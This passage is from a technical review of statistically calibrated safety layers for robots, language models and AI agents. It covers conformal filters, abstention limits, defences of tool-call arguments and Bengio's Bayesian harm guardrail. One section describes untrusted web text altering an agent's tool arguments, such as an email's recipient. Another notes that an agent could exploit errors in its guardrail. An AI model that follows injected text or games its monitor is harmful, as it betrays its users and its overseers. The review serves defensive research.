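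Prinster and colleagues searched from the strictest threshold towards looser ones, with limits on the average false share from 0.5% to 10%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average stayed at or below every limit. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. One of those methods, Learn Then Test, is designed to give a stricter guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, which explains some of its extra caution. The false share jumps whenever a claim drops out, which violates the smoothness condition in the theorem for thresholds, so the results support the procedure but don't test that theorem. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers.

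The second experiment did change the policy. In active learning, a model chooses which cases to learn from next, usually those it is most uncertain about. The researchers used data on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, and labelled unusual records as more likely to be infeasible. With a tolerance of 20%, the capped policy kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without a cap. The design of the test favoured this result, because infeasible records had noisier labels.

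The biomolecular design experiment used artificial test functions that imitate the problem, with sequences of 32 symbols, instead of real molecules. A small language model proposed improved sequences and learned from the results. Without a cap on infeasible proposals, they soon made up more than 80% of the total. The cap kept this share within the chosen tolerance, and the model still found better sequences. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A failure rate that high may be acceptable in a laboratory if failed proposals only waste time, but it would be unacceptable in a robot's safety layer.

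### First deployment in a new setting

A robot maker entering a new city has no record of how people there react to its robots. To use iterative updates, it needs a starting radius large enough to be safe for the first policy, and the 2025 paper assumes that such a radius is known. It then has to shrink the radius without a reliable value for κ. Under the update formula, moving a fraction f of the way from the current radius to the new quantile is safe for every κ up to 1/f − 1. Going halfway allows for a κ of 1, and going a tenth of the way allows for a κ of 9. With the worst-case κ of 38 for the simulated car, each update could move the radius only 2.6% of the way. Even if the quantile stayed the same, halving the gap would take 27 updates, or 27,000 runs at 1,000 per round.

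If the measured quantile is instead larger than the current radius and κ may be 1 or more, the formula gives no safe wider radius, because the errors could grow as fast as the margin. The robot then needs a backup policy.

Conformal policy control also needs a cautious start, since a policy that was safe in one hospital may be asked different questions in another. The designer can first run the safe policy alone and count harmful answers. About 300 cases without harm are enough to show a harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The designer can then raise the cap as data accumulate, without having to try a riskier policy just to measure a sensitivity constant.

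The method suits language models, which assign a probability to every answer. It works poorly for most robot controllers because they compute a single command for each situation, so the probability ratio between two such policies is usually zero or infinite. It also cannot introduce a manoeuvre that the safe policy never performs.

Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment, which still allows some reactions. If an action is a whole plan for passing a pedestrian, its recorded loss already includes the pedestrian's response to that plan. The weights become wrong when the policy changes which situations arise, or when people respond to the robot's habits. If people learn over several weeks that the robot always stops, they may step in front of it more often, and the same plan will have different outcomes. Iterative updates measure such changes in each new round, but their bound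 assumes that people react only to the current plan, not to earlier ones. In a new city, the maker therefore has to keep recalibrating after the policy stops changing, until people are used to the robot.

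## Safety filters built on learned world models

A safety margin in metres suits a robot that must keep its distance from people, but not a robot arm that pulls blocks from a wooden tower, because there is no simple formula for when the tower will fall. A safety layer for such a task can use a learned world model, a neural network trained on camera images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state z, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, and the model predicts how z will change after an action. Another network, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, computes the safety margin h(z).

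The latent numbers have no physical units, so the designer cannot convert an error in one of them into extra clearance. An error of 0.3 may correspond to a shadow or to a block that is about to slip. The model can also predict a safe outcome for a danger that its training data never contained. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model of a simulated car, trained on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted the outcome of a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A filter that checked h on this prediction would have approved the path.

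### Treating ignorance as failure

Their filter uses reachability analysis, which finds the states from which failure is unavoidable whatever the robot does. It computes a value V(z), the lowest safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

V(z) = min{ h(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. Reinforcement learning on predicted trajectories approximates V and also yields a backup policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

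Because V depends on predictions, a wrong prediction can make a doomed state look safe. Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of small networks alongside the world model, five for the robot arm. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next latent state. Their disagreement is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is an entropy, a measure of spread. If all five networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms cancel and u is zero. The measure thus ignores noise that the networks agree on and responds to ignorance.

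A sensible threshold for u is hard to guess. Suppose two networks predict the same noise level σ, and their means differ by a tenth of σ. In one dimension, u is almost zero, but with the same difference in each of 1,000 dimensions, it reaches 89% of its maximum, the logarithm of the number of networks. Seo and colleagues therefore set the threshold by split conformal prediction on whole trajectories. They score each calibration trajectory by a high quantile of its values of u, such as the 95% quantile, and set the threshold q to the conformal quantile of these scores. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 5% of the values in a new trajectory of the same kind exceed q.

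This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't limit missed dangers, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar cases, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also applies only to trajectories like the recorded ones, and the filter's own interventions may lead to different trajectories.

The filter then replaces the safety margin with

min{ h(z), b(q − u) },

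where b is a positive constant. The new margin is negative in known failures and wherever disagreement exceeds the threshold. Computing V from it steers the robot away from both in advance, instead of raising an alarm once the robot is already in an unfamiliar state. Of the three standard forms, this is closest to constraint tightening, since it shrinks the set of permitted states. The amount by which it shrinks them is not a bound on the prediction error, however.

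### Results in simulation and on a robot

In the first test, a simulated car had to stay within a lane, and all 1,000 training trajectories did so. The filter correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%, so its performance depended heavily on calibration. A detector that used only the predicted latent state, without the action that led to it, identified 56% of the unsafe states. This is consistent with the jumping car example, since the model turns unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions.

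The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. The remaining runs timed out.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar states only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 14% |
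| Both, with the plain spread of the ensemble | 54% | 18% | 51% |
| Both, with the disagreement u | 72% | 20% | 38% |

The filter works best when it accounts for both known failures and unfamiliar states, each of which contributes part of the improvement. Using the plain spread, which also counts noise, gave slightly fewer failures, but 28% of runs timed out. Even the best filter had a failure rate of 20%, far above what a designer would tolerate for a hazardous task. Seo and colleagues claim no guarantee for the filter as a whole, partly because reinforcement learning only approximates V.

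The filter was also tested on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. The model was trained on 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. Then 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse were replayed. The tower fell less often with this filter than with one that considered only known failures.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

The main objection to ensemble disagreement is that networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. Here all five networks also share an encoder. If it omits a thin cable from the latent state, every network predicts the same clear path and u stays low. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can still mispredict a familiar transition, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. The problem has been observed in the learned simulators whose disagreement barely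 tracked their errors under random actions.

The opposite mistake is to treat every new situation as a hazard. Blocks of an unfamiliar colour may raise the disagreement without making the tower less stable. The problem arose in one of the car simulations, where the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle. Avoiding it by driving out of the recorded area was safe, but the model had no data there. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside that area. A robot with only camera images would not have this information.

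Their first test could not reveal such a mistake, because the states missing from the training data were the unsafe ones. A more informative test would measure u both in unfamiliar scenes where nothing goes wrong and in the last second before violations. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of the moments before a violation and 85% of the harmless new scenes. The filter would then be detecting novelty, and most of its interventions in a new setting would be unnecessary. If it instead flagged only 10% of the harmless scenes, u would be a useful warning of danger. Failure rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, since a filter that stops the robot in every new scene also prevents failures.

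A model with high average prediction accuracy can still make errors that lead to an unsafe plan. In their review of safe world models, Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plans are feasible or which plan ranks as safest. A model might predict every pixel of the table correctly and miss only the cable, the one detail that should change the plan. Wang and colleagues propose checking which changes to the internal state alter the decision, how errors over longer predictions affect the ranking of plans, and whether the planner seeks out plans on which models disagree. A filter could pass the last check and still fail the comparison between novelty and danger, so a designer needs to run both.

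A filter that relies on u also needs a familiar state to which it can return the robot. Once the robot is in an unfamiliar state, its backup policy depends on the same unreliable predictions. Seo and colleagues therefore assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions.

### Worst cases in the latent space

Ignoring the noise that the networks agree on creates another gap. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the egg may land properly or flip over, depending on friction that the camera cannot see. A filter that averages over these outcomes may approve a risky movement. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead compute

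V(z) = min{ h(z), max over a of min over Q of E_Q[V(z′)] },

where Q ranges over distributions of the next latent state within a chosen KL divergence of the model's prediction. This is a distributionally robust method. As in worst-case disturbance sets, an imagined opponent chooses the disturbance, but here it changes the latent prediction instead of applying a physical force.

Conformal prediction sets the radius. After each recorded step, the encoder computes a distribution for the latent state from the new image. A trajectory's score is the largest KL divergence, over its steps, between this distribution and the one the model had predicted. One threshold then covers all steps together, as with the single trajectory score used in constraint tightening. The coverage is relative to the encoder's distributions, so a hazard that the encoder misses does not count as an error.

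The KL limit alone lets the opponent choose latent states that don't correspond to anything physically possible. Seo and Bajcsy add a detector, also calibrated on familiar data, that excludes unfamiliar latent states from the worst case. The earlier filter stopped when a latent state was unfamiliar, whereas this one disregards the prediction. This makes the filter less cautious about impossible events, but it also excludes real hazards that the model hasn't learned to represent.

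In a simulation where a car drifted by an unknown amount, the filter missed 6.6% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe ones. It missed 27.1% of unsafe states when the calibrated radius was halved. It wrongly flagged 73.3% of safe states when the radius was doubled, and 75.9% when the limit on unfamiliar states was removed.

In the harder simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. Seo and Bajcsy varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without giving the robot these values. They ran each filter 2,000 times with each of two controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate successful runs.

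| Filter | Reinforcement learning: success | Reinforcement learning: failure | Imitation: success | Imitation: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average outcome | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of ten samples | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 39% | 48% | 13% | 19% |
| Worst case, unfamiliar states allowed | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| Worst case, unfamiliar states excluded | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

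CVaR performed poorly here partly because a few samples from a 1,000-dimensional space rarely include the harmful outcomes, and some of the extreme samples are physically implausible. With the imitating controller, it caused fewer failures than the robust filter but rarely let the robot finish its task.

A run that avoids failure may still not complete the task. When Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human-operated runs under 20 physical settings each, the filter reduced failures from 47% to 11% but raised the success rate only from 33% to 34%. Most of the prevented failures therefore became timeouts. With the filter, 77 of the 100 action sequences avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 10 without it.

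Safety filtering reduced the failure rate on the real robot with the egg from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, the robot chose among eight candidate movements by their worst plausible outcome, which raised its success rate from 35% (7 of 20 trials) to 70% (14 of 20). With only 50 calibration trajectories for the robot, the tolerance could be no lower than about 2% per trajectory.

These tests varied hidden physical properties but did not introduce a new kind of hazard. Seo and Bajcsy warn that coverage may weaken under distribution shift and as the opponent pushes the predictions away from the calibration data. They enforce both limits on the opponent only through penalties, so the opponent may exceed them.

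### Calibrated probabilities from camera images

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) measures how unfamiliar images affect safety predictions. The system uses recent camera frames to predict the probability that a vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later. It does not correct the vehicle's actions or use any of the three forms, but a safety layer could compare this probability with δ.

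The predicted probability of safety is calibrated in two stages. The first stage fits a correction that maps the network's raw scores to observed frequencies. For one network, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.072 to 0.008 for predictions 60 frames ahead on a simulated racing car, and from 0.280 to 0.075 for predictions 90 frames ahead on a small physical car. The second stage sorts held-out predictions into bins, repeatedly draws samples from each bin, and computes an error bound for the bin from a conformal quantile of the gaps between predicted and observed safety.

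On ordinary test data, the bounds contained the calibration error 96% to 99% of the time, against a target of 95%. But they apply to averages over a bin, and they are wide for a safety threshold. The average bound for the racing car was 9.2 percentage points, so with a predicted 97% chance of safety, the probability of a violation could be as high as about 12%.

Mao and colleagues also tested the classifier that labels images as safe or unsafe on 500 images forecast by the world model. These images differed strongly from the classifier's training images, so a system can create its own distribution shift by predicting far ahead. The table shows how often the classifier judged an unsafe image to be safe.

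| Test system | Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Simulated pole on a cart | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Small physical car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The adaptation needs no new labels. It makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the classifier until it gives a consistent and confident answer across them. The adaptation helped in all three cases, but it rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. Mao and colleagues did not report whether the probabilities remained calibrated on these images. They expect the error intervals to widen for unfamiliar trajectories, but the width is fixed for each bin, so an overconfident prediction can fall into a bin with a narrow interval.

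### A shield outside the learned model

Zhong and colleagues use a learned world model to rank candidate actions and leave the hard constraints to a non-learned component. Training the model with an added penalty improved the calibration of its collision probabilities. The model predicts the outcomes of up to 16 candidate actions over two seconds and ranks the actions by a weighted sum of predicted progress, collision risk and other failures, with an extra penalty for disagreement. This score resembles a risk-sensitive objective, but it weights probabilities and does not measure the size of tail losses.

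A separate shield then rejects any candidate that breaks a fixed rule, however highly the model ranks it. For example, the shield checks joint limits and stopping distance. It also enlarges the robot's outline by a margin for sensor noise, which is a form of constraint tightening. If no candidate passes, the robot brakes.

In 600 simulated episodes per version, the original controller collided in 18%, the learned ranking alone in 9%, the shield alone in 4%, and the shield and ranking together in 3%. The difference between 4% and 3% is too small to show that the world model made the shielded robot safer, but the world model did raise the success rate from 55% with the shield alone to 62%. Separating the shield from the ranking also helps with computing time, since the shield takes 14 ms on the robot's computer and a full decision takes 590 ms.

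Zhong and colleagues did not test the system on unfamiliar inputs. They state that a new building, different lighting or a changed robot configuration invalidates the calibration of the collision probabilities. The shield's rules still apply in a new building, but they cover only hazards that its geometric model and sensors can represent. The shield may miss a transparent obstacle, and it has no rule for when a tower of blocks will fall.

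## Safety layers for language models and AI agents

A safety layer for a language model, like one built on a world model, depends on a learned score, because no simple formula can tell whether a written answer is true. The proposed action is an answer or a tool call, in which a software agent asks another program to do something such as send an email. If s is a score for the reliability of an answer, the safety margin is

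h = s − λ,

where λ is the lowest score the layer accepts. When h is negative, the layer withholds the answer, asks the user a question or passes the case to a person. For a harm score, where high values are bad, the margin is λ − s. Conformal policy control changes how often a model gives each answer, whereas these layers leave the model alone and filter its output.

Choosing λ is a form of constraint tightening. If the score were a calibrated probability that the answer is right, a designer who tolerates 10% errors could release every answer with a score of at least 0.9. Real scores are often too optimistic. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested language models on questions people had typed into Google and found that their average confidence was 81%, although 80% of their answers were wrong. The designer therefore raises λ until the error rate among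 released answers is low enough in recorded cases.

An exact check would make the score unnecessary, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a perfect guard exists only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not limit how rare the errors can be, so designers still have to decide how many refusals to accept in return for fewer errors. Refusals can also be dangerous, since someone who has swallowed the wrong medicine may need an answer at once.

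### The abstention floor

If a model makes too many mistakes, the layer has to refuse a minimum share of cases, whatever score it uses. Let μ be the average loss when the model answers everything, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The designer wants an average loss of at most δ among the released answers. If the layer releases a fraction p, those answers contribute at most δp to μ. The withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

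μ ≤ δp + (1 − p), which gives 1 − p ≥ (μ − δ)/(1 − δ).

Kotte's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.24 when it extracted names from news articles. With a tolerance of 10%, the layer must refuse at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of cases. If every output were either right or wrong, 240 of 1,000 would be wrong. Withholding 156 of those errors would leave 84 among 844 released outputs, or about 10%. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.42, the minimum refusal rate is 35.6%.

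A layer reaches the floor only if its score ranks the worst outputs lowest. If the score is uninformative, errors are equally common above every threshold, and the layer has to refuse everything. Real scores fall between these extremes. A model with 14 billion parameters got 34% of trivia questions wrong, so the floor was 22% at a tolerance of 15%. With the best score, the layer refused 35% of the questions. More calibration data cannot lower the floor, so a designer should measure μ before calibrating.

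Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets with up to six scores and four tolerances from 5% to 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. The calibration used a version of conformal risk control that limits the average loss among released outputs for 90% of calibration sets. The most efficient of three statistical bounds certified a threshold in 80 configurations. Of these, 72 came from one task, copying facts into a structured format, where the average loss was only 3%. None of the 80 exceeded its tolerance on test data, and over five random splits only one of 409 certified configurations did. The calibration is therefore reliable when it certifies a threshold, but it rarely certifies one for a model that makes many mistakes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates do not describe today's best models, but the formula applies to any model.

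A guarantee can also limit errors as a share of all questions, which is much weaker. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) limited the share of mathematics problems for which a model submits a wrong answer. Their score is the average surprise of the most surprising tenth of the words and symbols in the answer, so it is a CVaR within a single answer. On a hard set of problems, calibration cut wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, against a limit of 6.5%. But the model submitted correct answers to only 16.6% of the problems, so about a quarter of the submitted answers were wrong. Users see only the submitted answers, so they could easily mistake the 6.5% limit for a limit on the share of those answers that are wrong.

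### Moving to a new dataset

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example from news articles to social media. All 16 transfers had a tolerance of 10%. The average loss on the new data was at least 0.40 in every case, so any layer that met the tolerance would have had to refuse at least a third of the inputs. Fixed thresholds exceeded the tolerance in 14 transfers, and adaptive conformal inference also in 14 with each of seven step sizes. In the remaining cases, the layer refused almost all inputs.

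The printed update for adaptive conformal inference appears to have the wrong sign, so its result needs caution. A layer that releases outputs with s ≥ λ should raise λ after errors, but the formula lowers it. The results are consistent with this mistake, since in half of the transfers the layer released about 90% or more of the outputs even though their average loss was at least 0.43. A correct update would have raised λ until the layer refused most of them.

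Even with the right sign, the update would probably have missed the target. It counts each refusal as zero loss, so it controls errors as a share of all inputs, not of released outputs.

Adaptation did better when conditions changed gradually. When Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of each dataset and tested on the later part, fixed thresholds exceeded the tolerance in 15 of 25 configurations, while adaptive thresholds did so in one. When the share of difficult cases rose step by step, violations reached 56% with fixed thresholds and stayed below 12% with adaptive ones. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret without refusal rates, because a layer that refuses everything has no violations. An update with the wrong sign can also push a layer towards refusing everything, as happened in two of the 16 transfers.

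A monitor that received the loss of every output, including withheld ones, had no violations in the 16 transfers because it released nothing. A more informative test used a tolerance of 40% for one model's transfer from news to social media, where the floor on refusals was about 6%. The monitor stayed within the tolerance, but certifying the threshold required it to withhold 44% of the outputs, far more than the floor.

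### Learning from withheld answers

A safety layer often gets feedback only on the answers it releases. After a distribution shift, testing whether doubtful answers are safe then requires showing them to users. A layer that has become too cautious may never be corrected, because it gets no feedback on the answers it withholds. If a program or person also checks withheld answers, the layer can learn from them without exposing users to them.

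Kotte proves that with feedback only on released answers, no monitor can guarantee that the error rate stays within the limit at all times under arbitrary shift, unless it releases nothing. In the proof, an opponent makes the first released answer wrong, so the error rate starts at 100%. Kotte concludes that full feedback solves this problem, but the same opponent would defeat a monitor with full feedback, because it also has to release an answer before it knows the result. The theorem for that monitor bounds the average risk so far of all answers above a threshold, released or not. Full feedback therefore makes learning safer, but it cannot protect against a shift that begins with the next answer.

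Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, designed a monitor for models that an organisation keeps retraining on its own data, such as a hospital's question-answering assistant. A contract might require that at most 5% of released answers fail an automatic check, at every moment and not just on average over a year. The monitor keeps an imaginary stake for each of 15 candidate thresholds, much like the betting test for exchangeability. With a tolerance of 10%, it might multiply the stake by 1.05 after each right answer that passes the threshold and by 0.55 after each wrong one. If at least 10% of those answers are wrong, the stake cannot grow on average:

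0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1.

The monitor certifies a threshold when its stake reaches 300, which keeps the chance of any false certificate to 5%. With no wrong answers, this takes 117 right ones, and each wrong answer cancels about 12 right ones. The monitor then uses the loosest certified threshold.

The proof does not need exchangeable data, but it assumes that a threshold that has become safe stays safe. In the basic version, certificates are permanent, so the monitor would not withdraw one after a sudden deterioration. Another version discards all certificates at fixed intervals and needs about 100 to 400 cases to earn them again. The bound also allows the error rate to exceed the tolerance by an amount that shrinks as the number of released answers grows.

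In 480 test runs on eight datasets, the monitor never exceeded its tolerance. At the tolerances Khosravi and Huo highlight, from 5% to 25%, it released 29% to 72% of the answers. They then reordered two datasets in 16 ways to create difficult shifts. In the resulting 160 runs, the monitor had no violations and adaptive conformal inference had 135. But the monitor refused every answer in nine of the 16 settings, which contradicts the paper's claim that it kept releasing answers in every setting.

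The method also runs its automatic check on withheld answers. If a hospital's check gives an immediate result, the simplest design is to run it on each answer before release and block those that fail. A statistical threshold is more useful when the result comes too late to block the answer.

### Separate limits for tool arguments

Some arguments in a tool call matter far more than others. When an agent writes an email based on a web page, the page may influence the message text but should not determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) defines a violation as an argument that untrusted text has changed against the user's intention and that the safety layer lets through. The paper gives each kind of argument, such as recipients or account details, its own threshold and tolerance.

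A limit on the overall violation rate protects rare arguments much less well. If recipients and similar targets make up a fraction p of all arguments, an overall violation rate of δ allows a rate of up to δ/p among them. In the test data p was about 12%, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of targets to be wrong. Guaranteeing 1% for targets this way would require an overall limit of 0.12%, and the layer would then block many harmless arguments. On one benchmark, a layer with an overall limit of 10% had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every target that untrusted text had changed.

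The remedy is to calibrate conformal risk control separately for each group, as in Mondrian conformal prediction. The score compares an argument's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. When the score is too high, the layer restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise blocks the argument or asks a person.

The 145 to 531 targets recorded per model were enough to certify a limit of 1%, but the passwords and other credentials, at most 22 per model, were too few. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. This leaves a smaller version of the earlier problem, because the certificate covers only the pooled group, and a rare argument such as a credential can still be hidden in the group's average.

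They set a limit of 2% for targets and tested thresholds from one set of conditions on eight others, which had different models or kinds of interference. The comparison methods are simplified versions of existing defences. The table shows how often each method met the limit, how many harmless arguments it changed or blocked, and how many tasks succeeded when the layer restored trusted values.

| Method | Shifted conditions within the limit | Harmless arguments changed or blocked | Tasks completed |
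|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 0% | 35.1% |
| Labels that track untrusted information | 48% | 30.4% | 27.5% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 61% | 6.6% | 32.3% |
| Separate calibrated thresholds for each kind | 100% | 30.6% | 25.2% |

The separate thresholds let through no target violations in any of the eight conditions, but this result is experimental and not a formal guarantee, because the data had shifted. When the layer rejected flagged calls instead of restoring values, only 9.9% of tasks succeeded. The zero violation rate, against a limit of 2%, also suggests that the thresholds were stricter than necessary.

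Most of the robustness came from separating the kinds of argument. Fixed thresholds for each kind, without conformal calibration, also met the limit in all eight conditions. Calibration mattered more when Rahman and colleagues refitted the thresholds on shifted data, where it raised the share within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%. In a harder test, where the score had almost no useful information left, recalibration kept violations below 0.1%, but the layer interfered with 84% of harmless arguments, which shows how much its usefulness depends on the score.

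The experiments replayed recorded runs, so the agents could not look for another way to finish a task after the layer intervened. The guarantee covers only argument values, so an agent can still cause harm by choosing the wrong tool, omitting a necessary step or acting in the wrong order, even when every argument is correct.

### The worst plausible theory

These layers learn from recorded errors, so they have little data for estimating the risk of a harmful outcome that has never occurred. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory, updates it with the data, and rejects the action if any theory that is still plausible puts the probability of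 harm above a threshold δ.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their updated probability. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least a fraction a of the combined probability of the theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over kept theories of P(harm under that theory).

With probability at least 1 − β, this holds for all actions at all times, provided that

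a < β · P₀,

where P₀ is the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof resembles the betting arguments. When the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's updated probability does not grow on average. The true theory's probability therefore has at most a β chance of ever falling below βP₀. If it never does, it stays above a, and since the probabilities of all theories add up to at most 1, the guardrail never drops the true theory.

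For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 40%. The weighted average is 0.67%, so a layer that uses the average accepts the action at a tolerance of 1%. With a = 5%, the guardrail drops the least likely theory but keeps the one that predicts 2%, so it rejects the action. With a = 0.5%, it keeps all three, and the bound rises to 40%.

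The condition on the prior is hard to meet because the designer has to know a lower limit on the probability of a theory that nobody has identified. With 1,024 equally likely theories and β = 5%, a must be below about 0.00005. The guardrail then keeps nearly every theory that the data haven't practically ruled out. If the true theory is missing from the list, the bound doesn't apply.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the average rewards, giving 1,024 possible combinations. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Each run lasted at most 25 steps, and each setting had 10,000 runs.

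With a small a, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little reward. With a large a, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average harm probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows no clear practical advantage to using the worst case, even in a problem small enough for a computer to evaluate every theory.

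The kept theories form a kind of ambiguity set, since the action has to be safe under all of them. A Wasserstein ball includes many distributions that no sensible theory would produce. The Bayesian set can contain completely different theories, and it usually shrinks as evidence rules some out. The data don't have to be independent or identically distributed, so a theory may describe a change in conditions. But the set protects against an unexpected shift only if it includes a theory that allows for that shift. The prior over theories is also as hard to justify as the radius of a Wasserstein ball.

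Bengio and colleagues list several problems for a real system. It would need to estimate the probabilities of very complicated theories, quickly find the most cautious plausible one, and turn a rule in ordinary language into a definite event. Errors in a neural network's estimates could also invalidate the bound, especially if the agent learned to exploit them.

Later work has addressed parts of this list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail called Scientist AI, which estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This handles ambiguous language the way the worst case handles competing theories. LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, describes in *The Case for Scientist AI* how it trains a model to estimate whether statements are true. Contested claims enter the training data only as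 records of who said what, so the model has to judge their truth from other evidence.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formally bounds the probability that training produces a model whose use, with a guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the logarithm of those odds by at least a threshold. With a threshold of ln 2, it would block an answer that raised the harm probability from one in a million to two in a million, but not one that raised it from 20% to 30%. The guardrail limits only the relative increase in the odds, so a designer who also wants to limit the total risk needs a second threshold.

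According to the Canadian news outlet The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that other companies can attach to their existing models. LawZero would have to show that the guardrail's estimates remain reliable for rare harms. The bandit experiment could not test this because its list of theories always included the true one.

### Training for bad outcomes and changed preferences

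A filter can only withhold what a model produces, so lowering the abstention floor requires a model that makes fewer or less serious mistakes. Some researchers build caution into training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's judgements and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly on average.

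*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with CVaR, here the average reward of the worst fraction of answers. A model that occasionally gives a very bad answer can then score lower than one whose answers are slightly worse on average.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model for a range of tail fractions. During training, they vary the fraction and give it to the model as an extra input. An operator can later ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing without retraining the model. In tests with models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed nearly as well as models trained for one fraction each. Feeding the fraction directly into the model's parameters controlled the risk more reliably than describing it in the prompt.

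The objective computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. It therefore protects against an occasional bad answer to a given question, but gives no extra weight to a rare question that the model always answers badly. It also relies on the reward model, because a harmful answer with a high reward is not in the tail. Training does not certify the resulting model, so a designer still needs a calibrated filter.

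Penalising errors during training can also prevent a model from learning. Chen and Li analyse a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. When fewer than half of the submitted answers to a problem are right, the model scores higher on average by not answering, but then it gets less practice. In their simplified model of learning, a solver that starts with a 20% success rate recovers only if it initially attempts more than 36% of problems.

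Chen and Li compared this reward with one that counted only right answers, adding a calibrated threshold after training with the second reward. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem, the model trained with penalties got 29.4% of the main test problems right and 10.2% wrong, while the method with the separate threshold got 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong. The second method kept its advantage when the models trained with penalties received the same kind of calibration. CVaR training might also discourage attempts, since a refusal can score better than the worst answers, but Chen and Li tested only fixed penalties.

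Distributionally robust training addresses a different problem, which is that the people who use a model may have different preferences from those who supplied the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It minimises

max over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[training loss],

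where Q is a distribution of such pairs. The paper develops one version with a KL set and one with a Wasserstein ball. In its experiments, ordinary training did worse when the preferences used for evaluation differed from those used for training, and both robust versions did better.

The KL version changes the weights of the recorded pairs, so it can't give weight to a group that supplied none. Suppose 90% of pairs come from one group of users and have an average loss of 0.3, while the other 10% come from a second group and have an average loss of 1.5. A KL radius of 0.09 allows the second group's share to rise to about 25%. The worst-case loss is then 0.6 instead of 0.42, and training gives the second group more weight.

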